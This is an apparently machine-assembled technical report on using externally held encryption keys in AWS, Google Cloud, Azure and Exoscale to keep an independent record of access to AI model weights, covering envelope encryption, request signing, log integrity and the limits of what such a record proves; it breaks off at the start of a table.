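# Externally Held Encryption Keys as a Record of Access to AI Model Weights in the Cloud

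## How stored model weights are encrypted in a rented cloud

Cloud providers rent out storage and computers in their own data centres. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. A provider normally encrypts what its customers store and holds the key. A customer can instead keep the key outside the provider's cloud, in a key service run by the customer or a third party. The provider's systems must then send a request to that service when they need the key. Google sells this arrangement as Cloud External Key Manager, and AWS as External Key Store.

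An AI developer could use the same products for model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. The developer's key service receives the requests to use the key, so the developer can log them on a machine that the provider does not control. The developer then has a record of access to its weights without having to trust the provider to supply it. The record's usefulness depends on how the encryption works and who else could use the key.

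### Why the weights matter, and whose machines hold them

Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. A thief can use it without an account, avoiding any monitoring the developer applies to its users, and can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft of weights, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. It also warned investors there that state-sponsored hackers or its own insiders could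 get at proprietary information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One of its examples is a spy who takes a job at Anthropic under a false identity. A spy could use the same method to get a job at a company whose machines hold the weights.

Anthropic rents computing from several companies. It says that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and that Amazon remains its primary cloud provider. In a separate Anthropic announcement, Amazon's chief executive refers to a commitment to run Anthropic's models on Trainium for the next decade. Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed minimum payments that it owes even for capacity it leaves idle: $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant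 on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The amended filing of 10 November put the Google minimum at $121.3 billion and the Microsoft minimum at $47.2 billion, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. Anthropic has also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, on GPUs that SpaceX owns, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a Fortune report.

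In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and sales of Claude through their platforms brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. Leaving them is therefore not a practical response to distrust, at least not soon. Anthropic plans to depend less on them, but other companies' staff would still run the buildings. Under what it calls Anthropic Direct, outside partners supply the buildings and power and operate the data centres while Anthropic leases the capacity, UA.News reported.

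OpenAI is in a similar position, according to the reporters Muppidi and Huang. They write in *Future in motion* that younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others for computing power, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centres. For Google's own models on its own machines, the provider and developer are the same company, so there is no outside provider whose access an external key could record.

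A chip cannot run a model without loading its weights, so every cloud that runs Claude needs a way to make the weights readable. Encryption therefore cannot shut the provider's machines out entirely, but it can make them complete a particular step before they read the weights.

### One file, two keys

Suppose a developer uploads a single weight file to S3, AWS's storage service. Key services are not built to process bulk data, so having one encrypt the whole file and keep the key would be impractical. Google's key service accepts at most 64 KiB per encryption or decryption request, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, and the weights of a large model can run to hundreds of gigabytes.

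Providers get round this with envelope encryption, which means encrypting one key with another. A *data key* encrypts the file. A *key-encryption key* encrypts the data key. The storage service keeps the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file, and the key-encryption key stays in a separate system that does nothing but manage keys. That system is the provider's key management system: AWS KMS at Amazon, Cloud KMS at Google. AWS describes the upload in four steps:

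1. S3 requests a data key from AWS KMS.
2. AWS KMS generates one, encrypts a copy of it under the key-encryption key, and sends S3 both the readable data key and the encrypted copy.
3. S3 encrypts the file with the readable data key and removes that key from memory as soon as possible.
4. S3 stores the encrypted data key as metadata with the encrypted file.

To read the file back, S3 sends the encrypted data key to AWS KMS in a decrypt request. AWS KMS decrypts the data key with the key-encryption key and returns it. S3 then uses the data key to decrypt the file and removes the key from memory.

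The weight file is stored encrypted under a data key, and the data key is stored with it, encrypted under a key-encryption key. Someone who steals the disks therefore can't read either one. To decrypt the weights, they need the data key, and to decrypt the data key, they need either the key-encryption key or a system that holds it and will answer a decrypt request.

Only the data key is sent to the key management system, not the weights. Because a 256-bit key is just 32 bytes long, it is practical to keep the key-encryption key, k, far from the file, even in another company's building. Readers of many different files must all go through the same system, and Google Cloud cites this single point for auditing and restricting access as a reason to use a central key service. One key-encryption key can protect many data keys, and Google recommends a new data key every time a customer writes data.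 A developer that splits its weights over several hundred files could therefore have several hundred data keys, all encrypted under one k.

The same design limits this control, because the key management system returns a working data key and cannot control its use afterwards. AWS KMS does not store, manage or track data keys, according to AWS's *Generate data keys*. S3 is supposed to drop the readable data key promptly, but a program that kept it could decrypt the same file again without another request. A log of decrypt requests therefore records how many times a data key became available, which may be fewer than the times somebody read the weights.

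### Who can use the key-encryption key

**The provider usually generates and holds the key.** AWS generates it inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that do the encryption internally so that the key never leaves them in readable form. The customer writes a policy on who may use the key, and the provider's systems enforce it. According to AWS's *Key stores*, the design prevents anyone, including AWS employees, from retrieving a customer's key or using it without permission. Google similarly promises in Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* that no employee has access to unencrypted customer key material.

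These promises may well be true, but they describe the provider's own rules and engineering, and the provider also holds everything needed to decrypt the file. At Google, a master key protects the customer's software-held key, and Google's internal key service protects the master key, so Google holds every key in the chain. Google's systems also sometimes decrypt customers' key material without a customer's request, for instance as sensible maintenance when Google rotates the internal key that protects it.

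Customers who choose no key arrangement get a weaker version of this, in which Google owns the key, may use it for several customers' data, and gives the customer no log of its use.

**The customer can generate a key and import it**, which the industry calls "bring your own key". The customer creates the key on its own equipment, encrypts it for transfer and uploads it. A security module at AWS then decrypts it and re-encrypts it for AWS's own use. AWS says the customer remains responsible for the key "while allowing AWS KMS to use a copy of it". The customer knows how the key was created, can set an expiry date, and can delete the copy in AWS immediately. Until the copy expires or is deleted, AWS's *Protecting imported key material* explains, only the access policies that the customer has set on the key in AWS determine who may use it. Requests go to that copy and not to the original the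 customer keeps, so for the purpose of recording access, an imported key is the same as one the provider generated.

A customer can keep its encryption key outside the cloud. AWS calls this "hold your own keys" and calls the key an *external key*. When AWS KMS needs a data key decrypted, it must send the encrypted data key to the customer's system, which decrypts it and returns the result. AWS's *External key stores* explains that if the customer cuts the connection, AWS can no longer decrypt anything under that key, except what it can still read with data keys that some of its services briefly cache. AWS also adds its own layer of encryption underneath the customer's, so neither company can decrypt alone. The business software company SAP's *Customer-Managed Key Scenarios* also distinguishes between a key that the customer imports into SAP's system and one that never leaves the customer's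 own keystore.

AWS also sells an intermediate option, in which the customer owns and manages a dedicated cluster of security modules inside AWS's data centres. AWS forwards key requests to the cluster but, by design, has limited visibility into its logs. This gives the customer real separation of control, but a developer worried about AWS would still be keeping its evidence on AWS's premises and network.

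### Who writes the log

Both providers log key use for customers who manage their own keys. The AWS log, CloudTrail, records each request to generate or decrypt a data key and, by default, the name of the file concerned, so a developer can look up when a request involved a particular weight file. This is good evidence against many thieves. If someone steals an engineer's password and downloads the weights, the download produces a decrypt request, which AWS records and has no motive to omit.

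The position changes when the suspect is the provider, one of its engineers, or an intruder who has taken over the systems that control the cloud. Now the suspect may have power over the software that writes the log. An intruder with enough control to make the key management system decrypt a data key might also have enough to stop the entry, or to delete it later. An empty log is then what the developer would see if nobody had touched the weights, and also what it would see after a competent theft. (This is an argument from who writes the log. It does not depend on any provider having forged one.)

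Provider staff sometimes have reason to trigger a decryption. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* lists the reasons Google personnel might start operations that use a customer's key: resolving a support request, repairing corrupted storage, investigating a suspected outage, or checking that the customer is obeying the terms of service. Google has internal controls that make abuse harder, including a policy that its systems run only reviewed code. It also shows eligible customers some of its records of staff access, but these are still Google's own account of its actions.

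The developer could copy the provider's log to its own servers every few minutes. Copied entries would then survive deletion from the cloud, but the copy would still lack any entry that the provider's software never wrote.

An external key closes that gap by making decryption depend on the developer. The provider cannot recover the data key from storage without sending a request, which the developer logs. AWS confirms that customers with an external key store can apply their own authorisation to every request and log every operation on their side. Each approved decrypt request is a *key release*, which leaves the external key where it is but creates a usable data key in the cloud. The log of requests and answers is the *key-release record*. If it has no entries for a period, the provider obtained no new data key through the developer's service in that time, which an absence of entries in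 CloudTrail would not establish. The record does not cover the use of data keys already in the cloud's memory or of weights that a machine has already decrypted.

In its comparison of the options, AWS says that external key stores "are not recommended" unless a customer has an explicit and unchangeable requirement to keep keys outside AWS, and that they are no more secure than its standard service. AWS is not a neutral judge of whether customers need protection from AWS. But if the standard service works as designed, and nobody at AWS can use a key without permission, then moving the key elsewhere brings little benefit and adds a system that can fail. A developer wants its own log in case the design has failed or someone has bypassed it. AWS's comparison assumes neither has happened, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to.

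### What the products were built for

AWS designed external key stores for what it calls "regulated workloads", where a rule requires the customer to keep its keys outside the provider's control. It also presents them as part of its pledge on digital sovereignty, meaning a customer's control over its own data in AWS. Google's version has the same origin. According to Google Cloud, Key Access Justifications, which attaches a stated reason to each use of a key, comes only with Assured Workloads, a set of control packages for customers with regional, regulatory or sovereignty requirements.

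AWS and Google Cloud don't name any AI developer as a user in their descriptions of these products. It is publicly known that Anthropic relies on rented machines and is concerned about theft of weights. It is unclear whether Anthropic or any other frontier developer keeps the keys to its weights outside those clouds, so the case for doing so has to rest on how the products work.

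## How a decryption passes through the customer's own key service

With an external key, AWS KMS must send part of each encryption and decryption out of the AWS cloud and wait for the result. Google's product works on the same principle, with fewer parts on the customer's side. The order of the steps determines which machines can log a request and who holds a readable data key at each point.

### The customer's side of AWS External Key Store

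The customer runs the external key service, which consists of an external key manager and an external key store proxy. The key manager holds the external key and uses it to encrypt and decrypt. AWS allows it to be a hardware security module or software, and it can run in the customer's own building or another company's cloud, but not in AWS. The proxy receives requests from AWS KMS, passes them to the key manager and sends back the answers. AWS KMS never contacts the key manager directly. The proxy and the key manager can each keep a log.

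Key managers from different makers take different commands, so AWS KMS sends every customer's proxy the same generic requests and the proxy translates them. AWS worked out the format with vendors including Thales, Entrust and Fortanix, and published it along with a sample proxy that others can adapt. A developer can buy a proxy or write one. Writing one takes effort, but the developer then knows exactly what the proxy logs and when.

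Before storing any files, the customer registers the proxy with AWS and gives AWS KMS a credential for signing its requests. The customer then creates a key entry in AWS KMS that points to the external key by an identifier. S3 uses this entry like any other key in AWS KMS, so neither S3 nor the developer's existing code has to change. The customer cannot later change the identifier in the entry, although the key manager can replace the key material behind it.

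AWS KMS can send the proxy only four kinds of request:

- *GetHealthStatus* checks whether the proxy and the key manager are working.
- *GetKeyMetadata* checks that the external key is enabled and of the right type, a 256-bit key for the AES cipher.
- *Encrypt* submits something for encryption under the external key.
- *Decrypt* submits something for decryption under it.

These calls let AWS KMS use the external key but not copy it. Unless the proxy or the key manager has a security flaw, even an intruder with full control of AWS KMS would have to submit encrypted data keys to the developer's service, which could log every request.

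### Storing a weight file in S3

AWS describes the path for a typical storage service. For a weight file going into S3, it runs as follows:

1. S3 sends AWS KMS a request for a new data key, naming the key entry that points to the external key.
2. AWS KMS generates a 256-bit data key and encrypts a copy of it with key material that AWS KMS itself holds for that entry.
3. AWS KMS signs an encrypt request and sends it to the proxy. The request contains the encrypted copy and the identifier of the external key. The readable data key stays in AWS.
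4. The proxy checks the signature and passes the request to the key manager. Some proxies also apply the customer's own rules on who may use the key.
5. The key manager encrypts the already encrypted copy again, this time with the external key. The result goes back through the proxy to AWS KMS.
6. AWS KMS gives S3 the readable data key and the doubly encrypted copy.
7. S3 encrypts the file with the readable data key, destroys that key, and stores the doubly encrypted copy beside the file.

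AWS KMS already has a readable data key by step 4, when the developer's service can make its first log entry. S3 also has one from step 6 onward. If someone inside AWS copied the key at either point and used it later, the developer's log would contain only an ordinary-looking encrypt request from the day of the upload.

The developer can keep the readable weights away from S3 by encrypting them in its own software before the upload. AWS allows this with external keys and supplies a software kit for it. The developer's program then takes S3's place in the steps above, but AWS KMS still generates the data key and therefore holds it at some point.

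### Reading the file back

When a machine needs the weights, the data key travels the same route in reverse:

1. S3 sends AWS KMS the doubly encrypted data key in a decrypt request.
2. AWS KMS sends it on to the proxy with the identifier of the external key.
3. The proxy checks the request and passes it to the key manager.
4. The key manager removes the outer layer of encryption and returns what is left, which is still encrypted under the key material held by AWS KMS.
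5. AWS KMS removes the inner layer and gives S3 the readable data key.
6. S3 decrypts the file.

If the proxy denies the request or doesn't respond, AWS KMS cannot complete step 5 and S3 cannot read the file. This report calls an approval at step 4 a key release.

One key release can cover several reads when S3's optional bucket keys setting is on. According to AWS, S3 then keeps a data key for a few minutes and reuses it for further requests. A developer that wanted the fullest record would leave the setting off, which would mean more requests to the key service.

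Operations other than reads can also trigger a decrypt request. AWS KMS's ReEncrypt operation, for example, decrypts a data key with one key-encryption key and encrypts it again with another. If the new key is an ordinary AWS key, the external service receives only one decrypt request. AWS can then decrypt the new copy of the data key without sending the developer another request, so one approved request could give somebody lasting access. However, the request metadata includes the operation, so the developer's proxy could refuse every decrypt request that is part of a ReEncrypt.

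### Double encryption

AWS calls the two layers double encryption. Let d be the data key, E_prov encryption with the key material held by the provider, and E_ext encryption with the external key. When a file goes into storage, the provider computes the inner layer and the external service adds the outer one:

w = E_prov(d)

C = E_ext(w) = E_ext(E_prov(d))

The storage service keeps C. To recover the data key, each side undoes its own layer, with D standing for decryption:

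D_ext(C) = w

D_prov(w) = d

The external service works only with w and C and never receives d, so neither the developer nor any company running the key service for it can learn the data key from the exchange. An eavesdropper who broke the connection's encryption could not learn it either. This protection depends on the order of the layers, because if the external key supplied the inner layer, the provider would have to send d to the external service at every upload.

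Each side can remove only its own layer of encryption, so neither can recover the data key d from its stored copy C on its own. But AWS still has access to d, because it generates the key and recovers it after every approved decrypt request.

The inner layer also limits the damage from a break-in at the developer's end. A thief who stole the external key, the encrypted weight file and C would still need the key material that never leaves AWS's security modules. But someone who controlled AWS KMS and also had the stolen external key could undo both layers without contacting the developer's service, leaving no entry in the record. The record's reliability therefore depends on how well the external key is protected. AWS accepts a plain software key manager, which is convenient, but a developer worried about state hackers should probably not use one.

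Because of the inner layer, the developer cannot decrypt its stored weights outside AWS, even though it holds the external key. If somebody deletes the key entry in AWS KMS, the developer cannot recreate it from the external key, because each entry has its own key material at AWS. AWS or an intruder there could therefore make the stored weights permanently unreadable, but this would not reveal them. A developer would want another copy of the weights encrypted under a different key.

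The cipher AWS requires, AES-GCM, also detects tampering. The key manager will reject a made-up ciphertext, so a successful decrypt request means the sender had a ciphertext created earlier under the same external key. If the developer's service stores a fingerprint of each ciphertext it returns, it can match later decrypt requests to the encrypt request that produced that ciphertext. A developer that also records when it uploads each file could often work out which file a key release concerns.

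### The same trip in Google Cloud

Google's Cloud External Key Manager uses the same nested encryption. Google Cloud explains that each key has internal key material, which never leaves Cloud KMS, and external key material, which never leaves the customer's key manager. Google also stores a key reference, an address or path that identifies the external key to request.

The customer needs an external key manager from a company that Google supports as an "external key management partner". Google's service contacts the key manager directly, without the separate proxy that AWS requires. The key manager is therefore the place to record requests, and Google advises customers to turn on the key manager's audit log. A developer has less control over the log's format than it would with a proxy it wrote itself.

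For a weight file in Cloud Storage, Google's counterpart to S3, encryption takes these steps:

1. Cloud Storage submits a data key to Cloud KMS for encryption under the developer's key.
2. Google's system encrypts the data key with the internal key material, which gives w.
3. It sends w to the external key manager along with the key reference. If the customer uses Key Access Justifications, it adds a code for the reason.
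4. The external key manager encrypts w with the external key material and returns C.
5. Cloud Storage keeps C with the encrypted file.

To read the file, Google's system sends C to the external key manager, which removes the outer layer and returns w. Cloud KMS then removes the inner layer and gives Cloud Storage the readable data key. As with AWS, a developer that has only the external key material can't decrypt C outside Google Cloud.

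Google promises never to cache or store an external key and to contact the external key manager for each request. That promise does not cover readable data keys, which a Google service might keep for a while after receiving them.

Google also lets a "trusted sovereign partner" run the key manager for the customer. The partner creates and manages the keys and sets up the connection to Google. This would save an AI developer work, but the partner would be the first to hold the key-release record, and the developer would have to trust the partner to keep it complete.

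### When Google can create and destroy external keys

With *manually managed* keys, the customer creates the external key in its key manager, grants its Google Cloud project access to that key, and then creates a matching key version in Google Cloud that contains the key's address. To rotate the key (replace it with a new version), the customer must make the change in both places. Google cannot rotate these keys on a schedule.

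*Coordinated* keys remove that double work. The customer gives Google access to a defined area of its key manager, called a crypto space. When the customer creates a key in Cloud KMS, Google sends a creation request to the key manager, which generates the external key material and returns a path to it. The material stays in the key manager. Google can also request a rotation, when the customer asks or on a set schedule.

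When somebody asks Cloud KMS to destroy a key version, Google schedules the destruction for the end of a waiting period, during which the customer can restore the version. Google then destroys its internal key material and sends the key manager a request to destroy the external material. The data become unreadable once Google's material is destroyed, even if the key manager has not yet acted, because one of the two layers of encryption can no longer be removed.

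Coordinated keys give an attacker inside Google, or one who has taken over the developer's Google account, more ways to affect the developer's key service, but they do not give the attacker a copy of an external key. Google says that it cannot change the permissions in the external key manager or the customer's rules on which justifications to accept, and that its management requests fail if the customer withdraws permission.

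The power to request destruction of the external key material adds little risk. Even with a manually managed key, Google holds half of the material needed to decrypt, so an attacker with enough control at Google could already make the data unrecoverable by destroying that half. With a coordinated key, the attacker might also have the external half erased, but that half would already be useless without Google's.

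Manual management still has some merit for weights, because a developer with a handful of keys for its most valuable models would rotate them rarely, and automation would save it little work. Its key service would also never have to accept a management request from Google, so any such request in the log would be an obvious sign of trouble. AWS has no equivalent of coordinated keys, since none of its four calls can create, rotate or destroy a key.

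### Internet or private network

AWS and Google each offer two ways to connect to the customer's key service. The request can cross the public internet to an address the customer controls, or pass through a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that the customer sets up inside the provider's cloud and can link to its own premises.

AWS says the internet connection is easy to create and maintain but might not meet every customer's security requirements. Google's internet connection works in more places than its private one, including most multi-regions, which are groups of data centres that share customers' data. If an application moves between data centres in such a group, the new data centre starts sending the key requests. Google's private connection works only within a single region, but coordinated keys require a private connection.

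A private network keeps strangers on the internet from reaching the key service, which is a good reason to choose it, but it doesn't make the record more complete than a public connection would. Over either connection, a request that never reaches the key service releases no key, so the provider gains nothing by diverting the traffic.

The location of the proxy matters more. AWS lets customers run it inside their VPC, on AWS's own machines, while the key manager stays outside. A developer that did this would put half of its independent key service back under the control of the company it wanted to monitor. An intruder who controlled those machines could alter the proxy's log. They might also steal the proxy's credentials for the key manager and use them to send decrypt requests to it directly. Those requests would not appear in the proxy's log. The developer should therefore run the proxy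 outside AWS, or at least treat the key manager's log as authoritative.

### Which copies of the weights an external key can cover

Weights rarely stay in one place. A developer may keep the master copy in object storage (S3 or Cloud Storage), put a working copy on a shared file system, and load it from there onto many machines at once. An external key can protect only the copies stored in services that support external keys.

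Google Cloud's list of supported services includes most of the places where weights would be:

- Cloud Storage
- Compute Engine's persistent disks, as well as snapshots and images made from them
- Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs software across groups of machines: the disks of those machines and the secrets, such as passwords, that applications store there
- Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models
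- Managed Lustre, a file system built to supply data to many machines at high speed

The Compute Engine entry does not mention local SSDs, the fast drives attached directly to a machine. If a developer copies weights from Cloud Storage to such a drive, the record would show the key release for the Cloud Storage file but none for later reads from the drive.

On AWS, external keys work with the services that accept a customer's own symmetric keys from AWS KMS. At launch, AWS named S3 and Elastic Block Store, its service for virtual disks, and counted over 100 more. The developer has to choose the external key for each resource. AWS presents this as a benefit, because customers can reserve the external key for their most sensitive data. But an engineer could also mistakenly copy the weights to a disk under an ordinary AWS key, and anyone with access to that disk could then read them without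 adding to the developer's record.

### Microsoft and Exoscale follow

Google announced Cloud External Key Manager in 2019, and AWS launched External Key Store in November 2022. Microsoft promised the feature in June 2025 in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, as part of a package for European customers.

A public preview followed about a year later. It was open to customers whose Microsoft account team switched it on, according to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*. The preview had probably begun by 8 July 2026, when Securosys (2026), a Swiss maker of security modules, announced a proxy for it. Microsoft made the feature generally available on 20 October, according to Singal's *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Expands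 Sovereign Cloud Capabilities, Adds EU Data Oversight* (2026).

Azure's external key management feature extends Managed HSM, a service that gives each customer a dedicated cluster of security modules in Microsoft's data centres. Securosys' *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management* describes a request path similar to that of AWS. An Azure storage service calls Managed HSM, which relays the request to a proxy. The proxy forwards it to the customer's own security module, and the result returns by the same route. Microsoft does not build or run the proxy, but it publishes the interface so that customers can write their own proxy or get one from a vendor. The interface does not include calls for creating or managing external keys.

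Azure appears to differ from AWS and Google by not adding its own layer of encryption before the external one. The French technology company Eviden makes a key manager that works with the preview version of Microsoft's interface. Eviden's *EKM (External Key Management)* describes two main calls, which encrypt a data key under the external key and decrypt it again. Neither Eviden nor Microsoft mentions an inner layer of encryption. If there is none, the formula for Azure is C = E_ext(d), and the external service handles the readable data key at every upload and every decryption. Only the encrypted connection between Azure and the proxy would protect the key in transit.

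With a single layer, a developer that runs its own key service could recover its weights without Microsoft's help, using the external key, the encrypted file and C. But a break-in at the key service would be far more serious, because an intruder could collect data keys as they passed through. A developer that hired another company to run the service would also have to trust that company with the data keys, which AWS and Google do not require.

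As of September, Azure's coverage was also narrower. Support starts with Blob Storage, Microsoft's counterpart to S3, according to set-up instructions from the key-management company Fortanix (2026). Microsoft describes the scope more broadly, as data at rest in Azure services that support customers' own keys in Managed HSM. Support for Blob Storage would cover a master copy of the weights, but a developer would need to check every other service its weights pass through.

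Exoscale, a much smaller Swiss cloud provider, became the latest to offer an External Key Store when it opened a private preview on 3 November 2026. Exoscale (2026) adopted version 1 of the AWS proxy interface, so a compatible proxy works with Exoscale's cloud without modification. It encrypts in two layers, as AWS does, and promotes the "independent record of each use of your key" as a benefit. Parts of the interface may change during the preview.

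Exoscale is unlikely to host frontier models, but its adoption of the AWS interface matters for developers that spread their weights over several clouds. If more providers adopted that interface, one proxy could serve all of them and produce a single log. Google and Microsoft use their own interfaces, so a developer that rents from the three largest providers has to connect its key service in three ways and combine the records itself.

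| | Google Cloud External Key Manager | AWS External Key Store | Azure Managed HSM external key management | Exoscale External Key Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Announced in 2019 | Launched in November 2022 | Generally available since October 2026 | Private preview since November 2026 |
| System that receives the provider's requests | Key manager from a supported partner | Proxy supplied by the customer | Proxy supplied by the customer or a vendor | Proxy hosted by the customer, with the AWS interface |
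| Encryption of the data key | Two layers | Two layers | One layer, as far as Eviden and Microsoft describe it | Two layers |
| Connection | Internet or VPC | Internet or VPC | Encrypted connection on which both sides identify themselves | Encrypted connection to the proxy |
| Can the provider ask for an external key to be created or destroyed? | Yes, for coordinated keys | No | No | No, under the AWS interface |
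| Services relevant to weights | Cloud Storage, persistent disks, Kubernetes Engine, Vertex AI, Managed Lustre | S3, Elastic Block Store and over 100 others | Blob Storage first | None named in the announcement |

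## What the provider can and cannot forge in the customer's record

A developer that logs requests for its key wants to be able to conclude that it knows about every decryption of its weights. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Nobody can decrypt the stored weights without the external key.
2. Nobody can use the external key except through the developer's key service.
3. The key service logs every use of the key, and the provider cannot reach the log.
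4. Each request states truthfully who is asking and why.

If all four premises hold, every decryption of the stored weights appears in the log with its true reason. Data keys that stay in the cloud's memory are an exception to premise 1, and premise 4 depends on the provider's honesty. Premises 2 and 3 depend mostly on the developer, because they concern machines it runs or chooses.

### Other ways to use the external key

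AWS cannot copy the external key with its four calls, and Google cannot copy it with the eight methods listed in Google Cloud's guide to errors. Google's GetPublicKey method returns only the public half of a key pair, and the external key that protects weights is symmetric, so it has no public half.

Backups are a bigger risk to premise 2. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* recommends that customers keep redundant copies of the key in several places, with offline backups for high-value keys. This is sensible, because losing the only copy would make the weights unrecoverable. But anyone who restores a backup on another machine can use the key there without the developer's key service logging it. Because of the inner layer of encryption, the risk comes mainly from thieves with help inside the provider. The developer can reduce this risk by making backups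 that only another of its own security modules can load.

The key manager might also accept commands from systems other than the proxy, such as another application at the same company. A developer can prevent this by giving the weights their own external key and allowing only the proxy to use it.

### Keeping the log complete

A key service usually runs on several machines. Google recommends at least two replicas with at least three machines each, or at least four replicas for keys in a multi-region. That makes at least six or twelve machines, any of which might approve a request. The developer has a complete record only if it collects the entries from all of them. If each machine numbers its entries, the developer can detect a missing entry from a gap in the numbering.

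Each machine should also save the log entry before it returns the decrypted data key. If it returned the key first and crashed before saving the entry, the provider would have the key and the developer would have no record of it. For the same reason, a machine that cannot write to its log should refuse requests.

In its specification for the proxy, AWS calls for "appropriate measures" to protect the integrity of the logs and leaves the choice to the customer. One common measure is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and the key service computes a fingerprint for each entry e from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

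h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

The symbol ‖ means that the service joins the two pieces of data. Changing or deleting an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour, even its own administrators who run the key service, one of whom might be a spy, cannot rewrite older entries without being caught.

### Deleting, altering, adding and avoiding entries

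The provider can delete or alter an existing entry only if it has access to the machine that stores the log. If that machine is outside its cloud and the provider has no other way in, it can do neither. The provider can still put false details in a request before sending it, and the log will record those details as sent.

The provider can add entries to the customer's record because it holds the credential that makes a request valid. But it can't create an entry for a successful decryption that never happened. The key manager rejects made-up ciphertexts, so the provider has to submit a real encrypted data key, which the key manager then decrypts. The resulting entry records an actual key release, although the caller or purpose it lists may be false. Encrypt requests are easier to fake because the key manager will encrypt anything.

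An intruder at the provider might flood the record with entries to hide a theft among them. AWS's default limit for an external key store is 1,800 requests per second, which would allow about 155 million entries a day. Flooding is fairly easy to stop, since the proxy can set its own quota and a developer that loads its weights a few hundred times a day needs far fewer requests. An intruder might also name one of the developer's engineers as the caller so that suspicion falls on the wrong person, and a single entry with a false name is much harder to spot than a flood.

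The provider could avoid an entry altogether only by recovering a data key without the key service. To do that, it would need a copy of the external key, control of the key service, or a readable data key already in the cloud.

So if premises 1 to 3 hold, the log can contain misleading entries, but no entries can be missing. That makes it more useful for weights that nobody should be accessing. If a developer has archived a model and expects no access for months, a single decrypt request is a reason to investigate. For a model that thousands of machines load every day, an improper request could look the same as the legitimate ones.

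### How AWS signs its requests

AWS KMS signs its requests with the credential that the customer gave it when registering the proxy, and the proxy keeps a copy. According to AWS's *XksProxyAuthenticationCredentialType*, the credential has a 20- to 30-character identifier and a 43- to 64-character secret. AWS encrypts the secret before storing it.

The signing method is Signature Version 4, or SigV4:

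1. AWS KMS computes a hash of the request body, which includes the encrypted data key and the request metadata.
2. It combines that hash with the time and the address of the request, which includes the identifier of the external key. This gives a summary of the request, m.
3. It derives a signing key, k, from the shared secret, the date, the AWS region and the name of the service.
4. It computes the signature s = HMAC(k, m) and sends it with the request. HMAC is a standard way to compute a code from a message and a secret key.
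5. The proxy looks up the same secret, repeats the calculation and accepts the request only if it gets the same s.

A machine between AWS KMS and the proxy therefore cannot change the ciphertext or the caller's name without invalidating the signature. It could still resend an exact copy of a request, so AWS advises proxies to reject any request whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. A copy sent within five minutes would pass that check, but it would create a separate log entry with the same request identifier as the original.

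The proxy can also require AWS KMS to present a client certificate, issued by Amazon's certificate authority, that names the service and its region. AWS recommends that proxies support this check but doesn't require it, and Futurex's *XKS architecture*, a guide from a maker of key managers, lists it as optional. A developer should turn it on because it limits the damage if the shared secret leaks.

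### How Google identifies itself

Each customer project in Google Cloud has a service account, an identity that belongs to software instead of a person. Google Cloud instructs the customer to give that account access to the external key, and does not share a secret with the key manager. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* describes a key manager in which the customer's policy lists the service accounts that may encrypt and decrypt data keys.

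Google uses an identity token, a short statement it signs with a private key, to prove that a request comes from the account. The key manager downloads Google's public keys to check the signature. It also checks that Google issued the token and that the token names the key manager as its intended recipient, according to Futurex's *Test encryption and decryption*.

The token identifies Google's key service acting for the project, not the person who wanted the data. When Il-Sung Lee of Google presented the product at its launch, he told a questioner that the customer is "authorizing the entire service", according to a transcript Fortanix published.

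### What the developer could prove to a court or auditor

Suppose a developer finds a decrypt request in its log that none of its staff or systems made, and accuses AWS. The developer knows it did not forge the request, so it can infer from the valid signature that the request came from AWS KMS or from somebody who had stolen the secret. A court cannot infer this from the signature, because the developer has the same secret as AWS and could have signed a request that AWS never sent. SigV4 therefore cannot settle a dispute between the two companies, though a signature made with a private key that only AWS held could.

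Client certificates don't solve this. AWS KMS uses a private key to prove its identity when the connection opens, but that proof doesn't cover the requests it sends afterwards. A saved copy of that proof would show at most that AWS KMS had connected to the proxy, which it does every few minutes to check that the proxy is working.

Google's token is somewhat better evidence because only Google can sign one, but it may not cover the contents of the request. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud* shows a typical Google identity token made for a different purpose. It contains the issuer, the recipient, the account, and issue and expiry times an hour apart, but nothing about a particular request. If the tokens that Google sends to key managers have the same fields, a developer could attach a genuine token to an invented request.

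A developer that wants to convince outsiders needs other evidence. A hash chain helps a little if an outside party received the fingerprints at the time, because the developer can then show that it did not invent the entry months later, though it might have invented it on the day. A matching entry in CloudTrail would be much stronger, particularly if the auditor obtained it directly from AWS. But a dishonest provider would leave that entry out, so the developer is likely to have the least proof when it most needs it. The developer could still act on its own log by cutting off the key or moving the weights, without a court's agreement.

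### Matching the log with CloudTrail

AWS attaches an identifier to each request it sends to the proxy, and the same identifier appears in CloudTrail. AWS recommends that the proxy log this identifier so that customers can match the two sets of entries. A developer could run the comparison automatically every day and investigate any entries that do not match.

| What the developer finds | Harmless explanations | Serious explanations |
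|---|---|---|
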